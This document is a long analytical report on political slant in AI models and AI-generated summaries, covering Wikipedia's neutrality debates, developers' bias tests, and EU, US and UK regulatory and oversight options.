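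Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other founder, objects to this approach in *Revive the original neutrality policy*. He argues that people with different worldviews trust different sources, so an encyclopedia that decides which sources are reliable has already taken a side. He also thinks editors use the phrase "false balance" to justify favoring one view. One of his examples is the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Editors called it a conspiracy theory or refused to mention it while, he says, scientists were discussing it seriously.

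The example shows how due weight can go wrong while the evidence is still developing. But Sanger accepts that an encyclopedia can't include every view, because "there are many cranks in the world". He would include more views than Wikipedia does, but somebody would still have to decide which ones to leave out.

Wikipedia editors banned Sanger indefinitely in June 2026, after he promoted a project to change how the site represents different viewpoints. Bandler's *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’* (2026) reports that editors accused him of recruiting supporters outside Wikipedia, which he denies. Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026) defends the decision and notes that his draft project did not itself break the rules.

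Attribution can be just as contentious. In November 2025, Wales criticised the article "Gaza genocide" for stating in Wikipedia's own voice that Israel was committing genocide. He wanted it to report that governments, charities and legal bodies had both used and rejected the term. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) describes how this angered editors, who had spent a great deal of time weighing the evidence. One told Wales to "show your homework". Wales and the editors were appealing to the same policy, but they disagreed about whether the claim was an established conclusion or one side's position in a dispute.

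Wikipedia's editors handle such disagreements by continuing to argue and rewrite. Over three years, the article on clean coal technology contained 39 distinct facts in 142 different versions. An AI model writes a summary in seconds, usually for a single reader, and nobody who disagrees can object before that person reads it.

### How well models apply the rules

Clear rules don't seem to be enough to make a model judge neutrality as Wikipedia's editors do. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2024), the source of the clean coal example, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral Medium on passages that editors had rewritten to remove bias. The models saw either the old or the new version of a passage and had to decide whether it was biased. The best result was 64 per cent correct, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Giving the models Wikipedia's rules made no significant difference.

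GPT-3.5 flagged bias too often and Mistral Medium too rarely. The models relied heavily on strong words as a sign of bias. They flagged a sentence reporting that an advertisement had called Obama a hypocrite, although the sentence clearly attributed that opinion to the advertisement.

When GPT-4 rewrote biased passages itself, it deleted 79 per cent of the words that the editors had deleted. But those words made up only 37 per cent of its deletions, and it added even more words than it removed. Members of the public still considered GPT-4's version more neutral than the editors' about 70 per cent of the time. So a text can seem neutral to readers without following the community's rules closely. These models are now old, and the test covered only wording, not whether an article gave each view its due weight.

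Newer models still differ widely in what they rate as neutral. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, gave four models a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's policy and asked them to rate both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians. DeepSeek V4 Pro rated 86.9 per cent of the articles neutral, while Claude Opus 4.6 rated only 25 per cent neutral. All four models rated Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia, including Grok, which had written Grokipedia, though the difference in Grok's ratings was very small.

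Vlahos and colleagues then repeated part of the test without the definition. About 86 per cent of the ratings stayed the same, which they take as a sign that the definition had not favoured Wikipedia. The result also suggests that the ratings mostly reflected a concept of neutrality already present in the models. The models rated each article on its text alone, but Johnson and colleagues warn that nobody can assess neutrality without something to compare the article with, such as the balance of views in reliable sources.

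The point a model treats as neutral can also shift with the language of the prompt, as *Clash of Languages* (2026) found for all 11 models it tested. The direction of the shift varied by topic, so a developer couldn't correct it with one adjustment per language. In *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025), Wikipedia's editors report that models often break the site's neutrality policy by sounding too positive or promotional.

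The results on false balance are more encouraging. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether models retreat from the scientific consensus when users express doubt, and found that they generally don't. But with some models this seemed accidental, and it didn't carry over reliably to other subjects or later turns of a conversation.

### Is full neutrality impossible?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no AI system can be completely neutral. Their reasons don't all support the same conclusion.

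Every position, including the centre, is somewhere on the political spectrum, and even the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance. So no text can be neutral towards every view, including the view that tolerance is wrong. But a text can be neutral between two particular positions. Sanger gives the example of religion, where a text may be neutral between different Christian views of God without being neutral between Christian and Hindu ones.

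Fisher and colleagues also argue that silence helps whichever side is stronger. This counts against neutrality only if neutrality means equal effects rather than equal treatment. They point out that nobody can be sure of a text's consequences or its author's intentions. Readers don't need to know either to check the text's attributions and how much space it gives each side. Their technical reasons, such as biased training data and the randomness in every answer, show that current models fall short of neutrality, but not that neutrality is impossible.

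They agree with the philosopher Joseph Raz that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to approximate it, including refusing to answer, presenting all reasonable views, labelling biased answers, and having many systems with different biases. Each has a drawback. Refusing to answer, for instance, could prevent members of a minority from learning their rights.

This reply assumes that people can tell which of two texts is closer to neutral, and sometimes they can. Deleting an insult that the source didn't contain makes a summary more neutral by almost any definition. But cutting the forecast of 300,000 lost jobs from half the text to a few words makes the summary more neutral if neutrality means following the evidence, and less neutral if it means giving each side equal space. In such cases, treating neutrality as a matter of degree doesn't help, and developers have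 to choose a definition and defend it.

Wikipedia's early policy answered the same objection differently, saying that whether a text can describe a dispute in a way all the main participants accept is "an empirical question, not a philosophical one". Stray and colleagues' results partly support this view. On all 20 issues, at least one response scored above 0.60 with both sides. Scores rarely exceeded 0.70, though, and a score of 0.50 would mean that readers neither approved nor disapproved on average.

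### Letting users choose the slant

Developers could also let people choose the slant of their summaries instead of looking for one neutral text. Fisher and colleagues call this "reflective neutrality" when the system adopts the user's own bias. Offering a choice respects people's freedom to decide what they read, as they already do with newspapers. It would also keep one company's slant from reaching all its users in the same form.

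The main objection is that people may hear only what they already believe. Stray and colleagues would rather have some AI models that everyone trusts than separate ones for groups that distrust each other, though they see a place for models that openly take sides.

Demand for a personal slant may be weaker than expected. In Fisher and colleagues' study, responses that took the reader's side scored about 0.75, and two-paragraph responses scored just under 0.70. When people rated fairness, the difference was at most 2 per cent. Raters in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study tended to prefer unslanted answers. But people who rate a few answers from an unnamed model may behave differently when they choose a chatbot for everyday use. Fisher and colleagues cite other research in which people preferred models that reinforced their views.

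A visible setting that users can turn off respects their autonomy. A model that guesses users' politics and adjusts its answers without telling them disregards that autonomy and introduces latent bias, even if users like the result. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would show a system's leanings, but acknowledge that a biased model can still influence people who know about the bias.

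Letting users choose a slant is also easier to defend for values than for facts. A user could reasonably ask how the minimum wage looks to an employer, or to someone who cares most about the unemployed, but the forecast of how many people would lose their jobs should be the same in both answers. A company that offers a choice of slants still has to decide what to show users who don't choose one.

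## What do developers do about it, and does it work?

OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to be balanced unless users ask for a slant. Both companies write rules, train their models to follow them and test the answers. This seems to help with direct political questions, but there is much less evidence that it works for summaries, edited posts or the choice of sources.

### The written rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is in the public domain, so other developers can adopt it. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a model should discuss sensitive subjects without promoting an agenda. McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* highlights a rule against steering users through selective emphasis or omission. Taken literally, this rule would forbid both summaries of the Eastmere article, since each leaves out the other side's best fact.

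In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI promises to keep ChatGPT "objective by default, with the user in control", so the tenants' union could still ask for Summary A. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI also clarified in August 2026 how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which many loaded questions contain.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists the behaviour the company wants from Claude. It should avoid unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. If asked, it should make the best case for most viewpoints in words their supporters would recognise. These standards apply on Anthropic's own platforms. Other companies that build products on Claude can configure it to reflect their own values, so a news app's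 summaries may follow different rules from the Claude chatbot's.

The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 also gives the number of users as a reason for restraint. Because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

In its published template for Grok, X asks the model to challenge mainstream narratives. Google's stated policy on AI Overviews mainly covers when to withhold them.

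The rules leave the hardest decisions to the model. OpenAI expects balance where there are several "legitimate" viewpoints, and Anthropic expects it where there is no consensus. In Eastmere, a model would still have to decide whether the economists' forecast is an established finding or one view among several.

### From rules to behaviour

Anthropic uses two methods to make Claude follow its rules on political topics. In post-training, it rewards answers that fit a set of written character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to respect traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views, which is itself a mild political choice. Anthropic also puts the rules in Claude's system prompt, which it says can make a substantial difference but is "not a foolproof method".

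OpenAI reported in early 2025 that its models followed the Model Spec significantly better than its best system had the previous May. It had revised the spec in the meantime and accepts that this may explain some of the improvement. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a newer set of tests covering the whole spec. Models don't yet fully meet the spec, so the paper's description of it as a "north star" is fair.

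### OpenAI's test of loaded questions

In October 2025, OpenAI published a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged version from each side. On immigration, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged liberal version refers to "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative version says the country is "being invaded" and asks why the military isn't at the border.

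GPT-5 Thinking then graded the answers for five kinds of bias. The examples in the table apply OpenAI's definitions to Eastmere.

| Kind of bias | Example in an answer about the rent cap |
|---|---|
| Dismissing the user's view | Putting the user's phrase "tenant protection" in scare quotes |
| Escalating the user's language | Telling an angry tenant that landlords are indeed greedy |
| Expressing a personal opinion | Calling the cap a good idea in the model's own voice |
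| Covering the sides unequally | Mentioning the $1,100 saving but not the loss of flats |
| Refusing without good reason | Declining to discuss the cap because it is political |

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Even the example answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard didn't score zero. Among older models, the worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. GPT-5's scores were about 30 per cent lower than those of earlier models.

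The models were close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions, and moderately biased on charged ones. Charged liberal questions were more likely than charged conservative ones to get a biased answer. When bias appeared, it was usually a personal opinion, unequal coverage or escalation. Refusals and dismissive language were rare.

Unlike political questionnaires, the test examines whole answers and counts omissions. Its weakness is that the grader, GPT-5 Thinking, was also one of the models under test, and OpenAI does not report how often the grader agreed with human judges. Readers also have no obvious way to interpret a score of 0.1. The 30 per cent improvement is therefore better evidence of a change between models than of how much bias remained.

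### Anthropic's test of mirrored requests

A month later, Anthropic published a test of whether a model treats opposite requests equally well. It contains 1,350 pairs of prompts across 150 topics and nine kinds of task, such as persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. A pair on Eastmere might ask for one essay arguing that the cap will help tenants and another arguing that it will hurt them. If the first essay had three detailed paragraphs and the second only a few bullet points, the pair would get a low score.

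Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. It also recorded whether each answer acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused to help.

| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | xAI's |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Anthropic's |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Anthropic's |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Meta's |

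Anthropic treats the first four as about equal. The comparison with GPT-5 isn't quite fair, because Claude had a system prompt containing Anthropic's latest instructions on political topics and GPT-5 had none. But Gemini ranked first without one, so a model can do well without such instructions.

Anthropic checked its grader more thoroughly than OpenAI did. When grading even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 92 per cent of the time and with Opus 4.1 94 per cent of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 per cent of the time. But models that agree can still make the same mistakes. The graders differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but avoided the request. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether a polite evasion counts as unequal treatment.

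Even Opus 4.1, which acknowledged opposing views most often, did so in only 46 per cent of its answers. A model can score highly by writing equally strong essays for both sides on request, and still take a side when somebody simply asks a question. This may be why Grok 4 scored 96 per cent here, while a later version, Grok 4.3, gave only one side in 73 per cent of its answers to the Washington Post. The comparison is only suggestive, because the versions and questions differed.

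Both sets of results are now old. OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, four months after publishing its test. Anthropic has assessed political bias in each of its models since February 2025. It released its prompts and grading instructions, so anyone can run the mirrored test on newer systems or look for mistakes in the published results. Eleven days after publication, Anthropic corrected the share of Sonnet 4.5's answers that acknowledged opposing views from 28 to 35 per cent.

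### What less than 0.01 per cent means

OpenAI also applied its grading method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, and estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of all answers show signs of political bias.

Suppose that ChatGPT gives two billion answers a day, which would be about 12 a week for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users. The upper limit is then:

> 2,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 200,000 biased answers a day

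That is up to 1.4 million a week. But most of the two billion answers have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers must be much higher than the overall rate. The political share of ChatGPT's answers is unknown, so the table uses the shares in Claude conversations (0.5 per cent) and in Zu's collection (3.9 per cent) as a rough range.

| Share of answers that are political | Political answers a day | Highest share that could be biased |
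|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 million | 2% |
| 3.9% | 78 million | 0.26% |

Either rate would still be low, and far below the 16 per cent rate of one-sided left-leaning answers that the LessWrong author got from GPT-5.5 under the most realistic conditions. The author's questions were all about contested issues, whereas real political requests are often for practical help, such as explaining a form. The two tests also used different models and different standards for what counts as bias.

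OpenAI doesn't give the size of its sample or explain how high an answer had to score to count as biased. If it had found no biased answers, it would have needed a sample of about 30,000 answers to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 0.01 per cent.

That threshold matters because slant can be both weak and common. For example, a grader looking for signs of bias might well have passed most of GPT-4o's default history summaries.

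### Slant that the tests don't measure

OpenAI left web search out of its test because separate systems find and select the sources. The test would therefore have missed the partisan news sites that ChatGPT cited when answering NewsGuard's election questions.

Testing a model's direct answers is also a poor substitute for testing its edits. Tsirtsis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the opinions models stated and the slant of their edits. Squaring this gives about 0.17, so stated opinions accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation in slant. A company could remove every political opinion from its chatbot's answers, and its writing tool could still change what users appear to believe.

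Summaries need a test of their own as well. Neither company describes giving a model an article and checking which facts survive.

Both companies concentrated on the United States. OpenAI says early results suggest that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions, but this doesn't show they are equally rare there. Anthropic tested only single answers to short prompts, so it could not detect a slant that builds up over a long conversation. It also weighted every topic equally, so a minor dispute affected the score as much as immigration did.

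### Reducing one distortion can worsen another

Alessa and colleagues tried 18 methods of reducing the distortions they had measured. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on product reviews, from the first version of their paper. Coverage measures how closely the summary resembles the three parts of the source on average, so higher is better. Lower is better for the other two measures.

| Method | Coverage | Summary favours the opening | Framing changed |
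|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.843 | 7.0% | 14.5% |
| Summarise each third separately, with equal space | 0.910 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Adjust randomness to keep the wording equally unpredictable | 0.902 | 15.5% | 13.8% |
| Shuffle the source's sentences first | 0.891 | 11.5% | 21.2% |
| Make negative words less likely | 0.858 | 18.4% | 13.6% |
| Tell the model to be unbiased | 0.889 | 22.9% | 15.2% |

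All five methods improved coverage but also produced more summaries that favoured the opening. This is odd for the method that gives each third of the text equal space, and it may reflect a weakness in the measure, which compares the opening only with the middle.

None of the methods improved framing much. The largest reduction was from 14.5 to 13.6 per cent, or nine reviews in a thousand, which chance or grading errors could easily explain. The method that produced it made negative words less likely, which is also an editorial decision.

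The largest gains came in a different task, checking whether recent news was true. Alessa and colleagues prompted models to give a confidence level with each verdict. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, then correctly judged both the true and the falsified version of a story 29 per cent of the time, up from 8 per cent. For Llama 3 8B, the figure fell from 21 to 19 per cent. Llama's stated confidence was high for at least 98 per cent of these verdicts, so showing it to users would have misled them.

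These models are old and small, and newer ones may respond better. The general difficulty will probably remain, because giving more of a short summary to one part of the source leaves less room for the others.

### Better instructions

Changing a model's instructions is cheaper than retraining it, but how well it works depends on the task. A general instruction to be neutral, which Stanford Graduate School of Business calls "just a small tweak", helped with open political questions but barely changed how models framed summaries.

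Telling models to preserve the user's meaning didn't keep slant out of edited posts, but Tsirtsis and colleagues say the slant is easy to control with other simple changes to the instructions. As they told a model to take an increasingly conservative point of view, its tendency to make posts more favourable to abortion weakened and eventually reversed.

This shows that a company can shift the slant, but removing it is harder. An instruction that cancels the lean on abortion will probably also affect edits about guns, feminism and religion, where the original lean may have been weaker or in the opposite direction. Models already made posts less favourable to atheism, and a conservative instruction could strengthen that lean. A developer would have to measure the effect on each subject and do so again whenever the model changed.

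X's template is a simpler case, since removing one guideline left no statistically significant imbalance in Grok's explanations.

### Sources, notices and settings

Most AI search products link to their sources. Few readers click the links in Google's AI Overviews, but those links allowed the researchers Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery to check tens of thousands of claims against the pages each Overview cited.

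Companies can also announce changes in a model's behaviour, as OpenAI does in dated notes for ChatGPT. Some of these notes describe editorial decisions without calling them that. In February 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant to put the most important information first more reliably. In March, it announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer unnecessary caveats. Somebody has to decide what is most important about a rent cap, for example, and a caveat may be the only mention of the opposing case. In the notes, OpenAI presents both changes as improvements in quality and style, and reports no test of how they affected political answers.

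A notice can only cover changes that the company knows about. When OpenAI shortened some of ChatGPT's thinking times in January 2026, it accidentally shortened another and took 25 days to restore it. Automatic monitoring can catch problems faster. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model within a week because its monitoring tools detected an increase in flagged content. A developer could also monitor political slant by running a fixed set of articles through every new version and comparing the summaries.

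User settings mostly control how responses sound. In ChatGPT, people can choose a base style and tone and adjust its warmth and how many emoji it uses. None of these settings determines which facts come first or how much space each side gets. Users can type their own instructions, but they first have to suspect a problem. No experiment seems to have tested whether notices or settings make readers less susceptible to a slanted summary.

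Publishing the system prompt has the clearest record of helping researchers find a fault. Anthropic publishes the prompt for its Claude chatbot, and X released its template, which allowed Tsirtsis and colleagues to test it line by line. Few users will read such a prompt, but they can benefit if researchers find a problem and the company corrects it.

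## Who may oversee these choices?

xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, after an unauthorised change had made the chatbot bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. That is why researchers could later trace a slant in Grok's explanations to a single guideline. But xAI published the prompts voluntarily and could stop at any time. Whether an outsider can insist on seeing such instructions, or on changing them, depends largely on where the outsider is. The European Union has laws on large online services and AI models, the United States government has used its power as a customer, and the United Kingdom has used competition law.

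### What EU law covers

Tsirtsis and colleagues are among those who think EU law leaves a gap. They examined the AI Act, which regulates AI systems and models, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines. They conclude that it is a problem when a model tilts people's posts or explanations, but that the law allows it.

| Provision | What it requires | Why unintended slant may fall outside it |
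|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | Developers mark AI-generated content, and some publishers of AI text on matters of public interest disclose it | A label doesn't tell readers which way a text leans |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models document their training, tests and limitations | It is unclear whether they must test for slant or disclose it |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce "systemic risks" | Slant may not count as a systemic risk |
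| AI Act, Annex III | Systems intended to influence elections or voting face strict checks | Few summary tools have that purpose |
| DSA, Article 34 | The largest platforms and search engines assess systemic risks, including effects on civic discourse | Nobody has proved that slanted AI text has such effects |
| DSA, Article 37 | These services pay for yearly independent audits | Auditors check only the duties that apply |
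| DSA, Article 40 | These services give approved researchers data | The research must concern systemic risks |

Most of the AI Act now applies, although Tsirtsis and colleagues describe it as not yet in force. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and enforcement began a year later. Since 2 December 2026, the duty to mark AI-generated content has also covered certain systems already on the market. The main exception is Annex III, because a mid-2026 amendment postponed its rules to December 2027.

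The gap comes partly from the Act's focus on intention. Annex III covers systems "intended to be used" for influencing voters, and a browser's summary button isn't intended for that. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that the Act could apply if researchers showed that these tools do change votes. That seems optimistic, since showing an effect doesn't prove that the company intended it. But a company that knew about the effect and kept the design would have a weaker defence.

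Article 55 applies by default to models whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but whether it covers editorial choices depends on what counts as a systemic risk. The Act's preamble gives illegal, false and discriminatory content as examples, and Summary A of the Eastmere article is none of these. The preamble also mentions harmful bias that endangers "communities or societies", which leaves room for a broader interpretation. The code of practice that the Commission recommends to developers lists "harmful manipulation" among the risks, but defines it as a strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, and it is hard to call a habit strategic if nobody chose it.

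Article 50 has exceptions too. A news site needn't disclose AI text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The marking duty exempts tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change the meaning. A tool that turned a post against feminism into one supporting it could hardly qualify for that exemption. But the required mark is meant for machines to detect, so the post's readers might never see it.

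### The contrary reading

The DSA fits better than the AI Act, as Tsirtsis and colleagues partly concede. Article 34 of the DSA lists negative effects on civic discourse and elections among the systemic risks. But the researchers doubt that judges would count slanted edits among these risks, because the effect on public debate is unproven and the texts needn't be false or misleading. In the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*, Sandra Wachter, one of the researchers, describes such influence as something "the law has yet to catch up with".

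However, Article 34 covers "actual or foreseeable" effects, so a company can't wait for proof before it assesses a risk. These effects also need not come from false content. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the required assessment covers how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. They add that Article 34 names media pluralism separately, so OpenAI should also examine which publishers its citations make visible.

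The wording supports this reading, but it may make little practical difference. Article 34 requires a company to assess a risk, and another article requires it to take reasonable measures against that risk, but neither bans slant. The company writes the assessment itself, and it could argue from current evidence that its summaries have only a tiny effect on opinion.

These duties will soon apply to a chatbot for the first time. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users there. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

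Most people don't use ChatGPT only as a search engine, and it is unclear how many of its other uses the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare it to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messages. They think the chat function could still count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment. If it doesn't, an answer about the Eastmere rent cap might be subject to the DSA only when ChatGPT searches the web to produce it. The legal scholar Tobias Mast also thinks the classification is defensible, but that its consequences depend on how the Commission applies it, since ChatGPT works differently from a traditional search engine (Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*).

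The DSA covers AI Overviews as part of Google Search, which the Commission designated in 2023. MLex's *Google's AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU's DSA* reports that Google submitted a risk assessment before launching them in the EU. AlgorithmWatch, a German research and campaign group, complained in October 2025 that the details were "mysterious". In April 2026, Italy's communications regulator asked the Commission to investigate AI Overviews and AI Mode over possible harm to publishers and media pluralism (Reuters' *Italy's media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools* (2026)). These complaints mostly concern lost visits and income, and a case about the wording of a summary would be new.

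### The US order on "woke AI"

American law has no equivalent of the DSA. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful about facts, acknowledge uncertainty, and be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in the models' output unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

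The order is narrower than its title suggests, since it doesn't apply to the chatbots that the public uses. A company can also meet the neutrality condition partly through disclosure, such as by giving the agency its system prompt, written specifications or test results. But a supplier that loses a contract for breaking the rules may have to pay for removing its model.

The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Agencies must obtain a basic set of documents about each model, including its acceptable-use policy, and provide a way for users to report biased answers. They can ask for more, such as training details and bias test results. The guidance sets no minimum score for models.

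The order's effect on what models write is hard to see. OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests of political bias a few months after the order, but Anthropic had begun such testing before it. Most models in the Washington Post's comparison still leaned left eleven months after the order, but the comparison didn't cover the versions sold to the government, so it can't show that the order failed. Suppliers give their documents to agencies, so it is difficult for anyone else to check them.

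The order has the same gap as Annex III. It prohibits judgments that developers encode intentionally, but much of the slant researchers describe seems to be a side effect of training data, ratings or instructions about something else. An agency could buy a model that reliably writes like Summary A and find no intentional judgment in its documents.

Its idea of neutrality is also disputed. The only ideology it names as an example of dogma is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and its examples of biased AI are ones conservatives had complained about, such as pictures that changed the race or sex of historical figures. Supporters can reply that these were real failures, and that inaccurate pictures of history are no use to a government department. Still, a later president could keep the same rules and name different dogmas.

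### Whose speech is a summary?

A law applying the order's conditions to every chatbot would probably conflict with the First Amendment, which protects private speech from government control. In 1974, the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that forced newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the justices also treated a social media company's selection and arrangement of other people's posts as expression. They wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance".

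It is less clear that a model's output is anybody's speech. The law professors Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the First Amendment generally protects it, both because companies make choices about what their models will write and because users have a right to receive information. Law professor Peter Salib argues that it isn't protected, because nobody at the company intends or even knows about a particular answer. Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly questioned in *Moody* whether a person with free-speech rights has made the choice when a platform lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful.

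The courts haven't decided who may oversee these choices. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court will rule on that decision.

A company's free-speech claim is strongest when it has made a deliberate choice. X's guideline about challenging mainstream narratives resembles an editor's instruction to a reporter, but a small model's political shift after training on sports teams doesn't express anyone's opinion. On this view, the government would have more freedom to regulate accidental slant than intentional slant, although regulators find intentional slant easier to define. Users' right to receive information could still protect both.

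The government has more freedom as a customer, because it can decide what to buy, but that freedom also has limits. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled that the government couldn't require organisations to adopt an official position on prostitution to receive money to fight AIDS. A rule about the model an agency uses is therefore easier to defend than one about everything the supplier publishes.

Even compulsory disclosure can raise free-speech problems. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The judges thought the law probably forced companies to speak about controversial subjects. A company ordered to publish the instructions it gives its AI model on abortion or immigration could make the same argument.

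### Competition cases and control of the summary

Competition authorities have already changed how AI Overviews work, though mainly to protect publishers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed two rules on Google in June 2026. The *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (CMA, 2026) gives publishers control over the use of their search content in generative AI. The CMA calls publishers' right to keep this content out of AI features in search a world first. The *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (CMA, 2026) requires Google to rank ordinary results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including within its AI features.

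The Professional Publishers Association welcomed the rules but criticised a six-month exemption for experiments with new search features (Press Gazette's *CMA says Google rankings must be fairer and more transparent*). AI search is changing so quickly that a feature could considerably affect a publisher's traffic before the ranking rule fully applies to it.

The Commission opened an antitrust inquiry into Google in December 2025. According to DW, it is examining whether publishers are paid fairly and can refuse to supply content for AI results without losing access to other Google services. Google said the complaint "risks stifling innovation". In September 2026, the Commission asked publishers about an opt-out that Google had announced in June (Reuters, *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*, 2026). Five groups of French publishers have since submitted evidence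 from the launch of AI Overviews in France on 22 July (Rijo, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, 2026). Google could face a fine of up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue.

These cases affect whose material a summary can use, but they don't regulate its content. Under the British rules, Eastmere's newspaper could withdraw its article about the rent cap from AI Overviews, but it couldn't make Google mention the loss of flats. Withdrawal could make the summary worse if careful publishers leave and partisan websites stay. State media gained a larger share of web text in a similar way after public broadcasters blocked the programs that collect it.

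Competition between AI companies might do more to limit a shared slant. In July 2026, the EU ordered Google to share search data and open Android to rival AI services (Euronews, *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services*, 2026). The CMA (2026) has proposed measures to help people choose their search provider on Android phones and in Chrome. More suppliers would reduce the influence of any one company's habits, provided the new models don't all share the same slant.

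### Private or public control

One advantage of leaving these choices to companies is that no official can order a flattering summary of the government. Companies can also correct mistakes quickly, and dissatisfied users can go elsewhere. But users won't leave over a slant they haven't noticed, and two companies handle most Americans' prompts. Nobody elected the people who write the instructions, and some of them have strong political interests.

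Governments are at least answerable to voters and courts, but they are also a party to many of the disputes that models summarise. Eastmere's council would be a poor judge of whether an account of its own vote was fair. Public control can go as far as it does in China, where rules require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. Democracies have more safeguards, but a term as broad as "civic discourse" gives regulators considerable discretion. Governments can also influence a company's models without a formal order, by threatening its contracts. Apple reportedly changed its training instructions about Trump's supporters when no law required it.

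Oversight has become a political dispute. In December 2025, the US government barred five people from entering the country, accusing them of promoting censorship. They were Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had promoted the DSA, and four people from organisations that monitor hate speech and disinformation. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that the EU can enforce its rules effectively in this climate.

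### Audits, data and prompts

Several proposals would give outsiders the power to examine a model without giving anyone the power to dictate its wording. Independent audits are the most developed of these. An auditor could publish how often each new version of a summary tool omits each side's main argument. If the omission rate is p₁ before an update and p₂ afterwards, the number of summaries needed from each version is roughly:

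> n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.84 gives the auditor an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 per cent significance level. For a rise from 10 to 15 per cent, n is 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 separate articles. Xia and colleagues collected twenty times as many from each browser, so collecting enough articles is not the main obstacle.

Deciding what the auditor should measure is harder. A pass mark for neutrality would require an official definition, which would bring back the problem of government control. An auditor could instead report several measures, such as fidelity to the source and the space given to each side, and let readers judge. By contrast, the DSA's yearly audits check whether a company has met its legal duties, and the company chooses and pays the auditor.

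Outside tests also can't show how many people saw a summary or whether the system adapted it to them, so researchers need the company's data. Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data, and AlgorithmWatch submitted one of the first requests, asking Google how many people still visit websites after seeing an AI Overview. ChatGPT's designation extends this right to OpenAI's data. Other researchers can demand only publicly accessible data, which is useful on X, where posts are public, but much less useful for a chatbot whose answers appear in private conversations.

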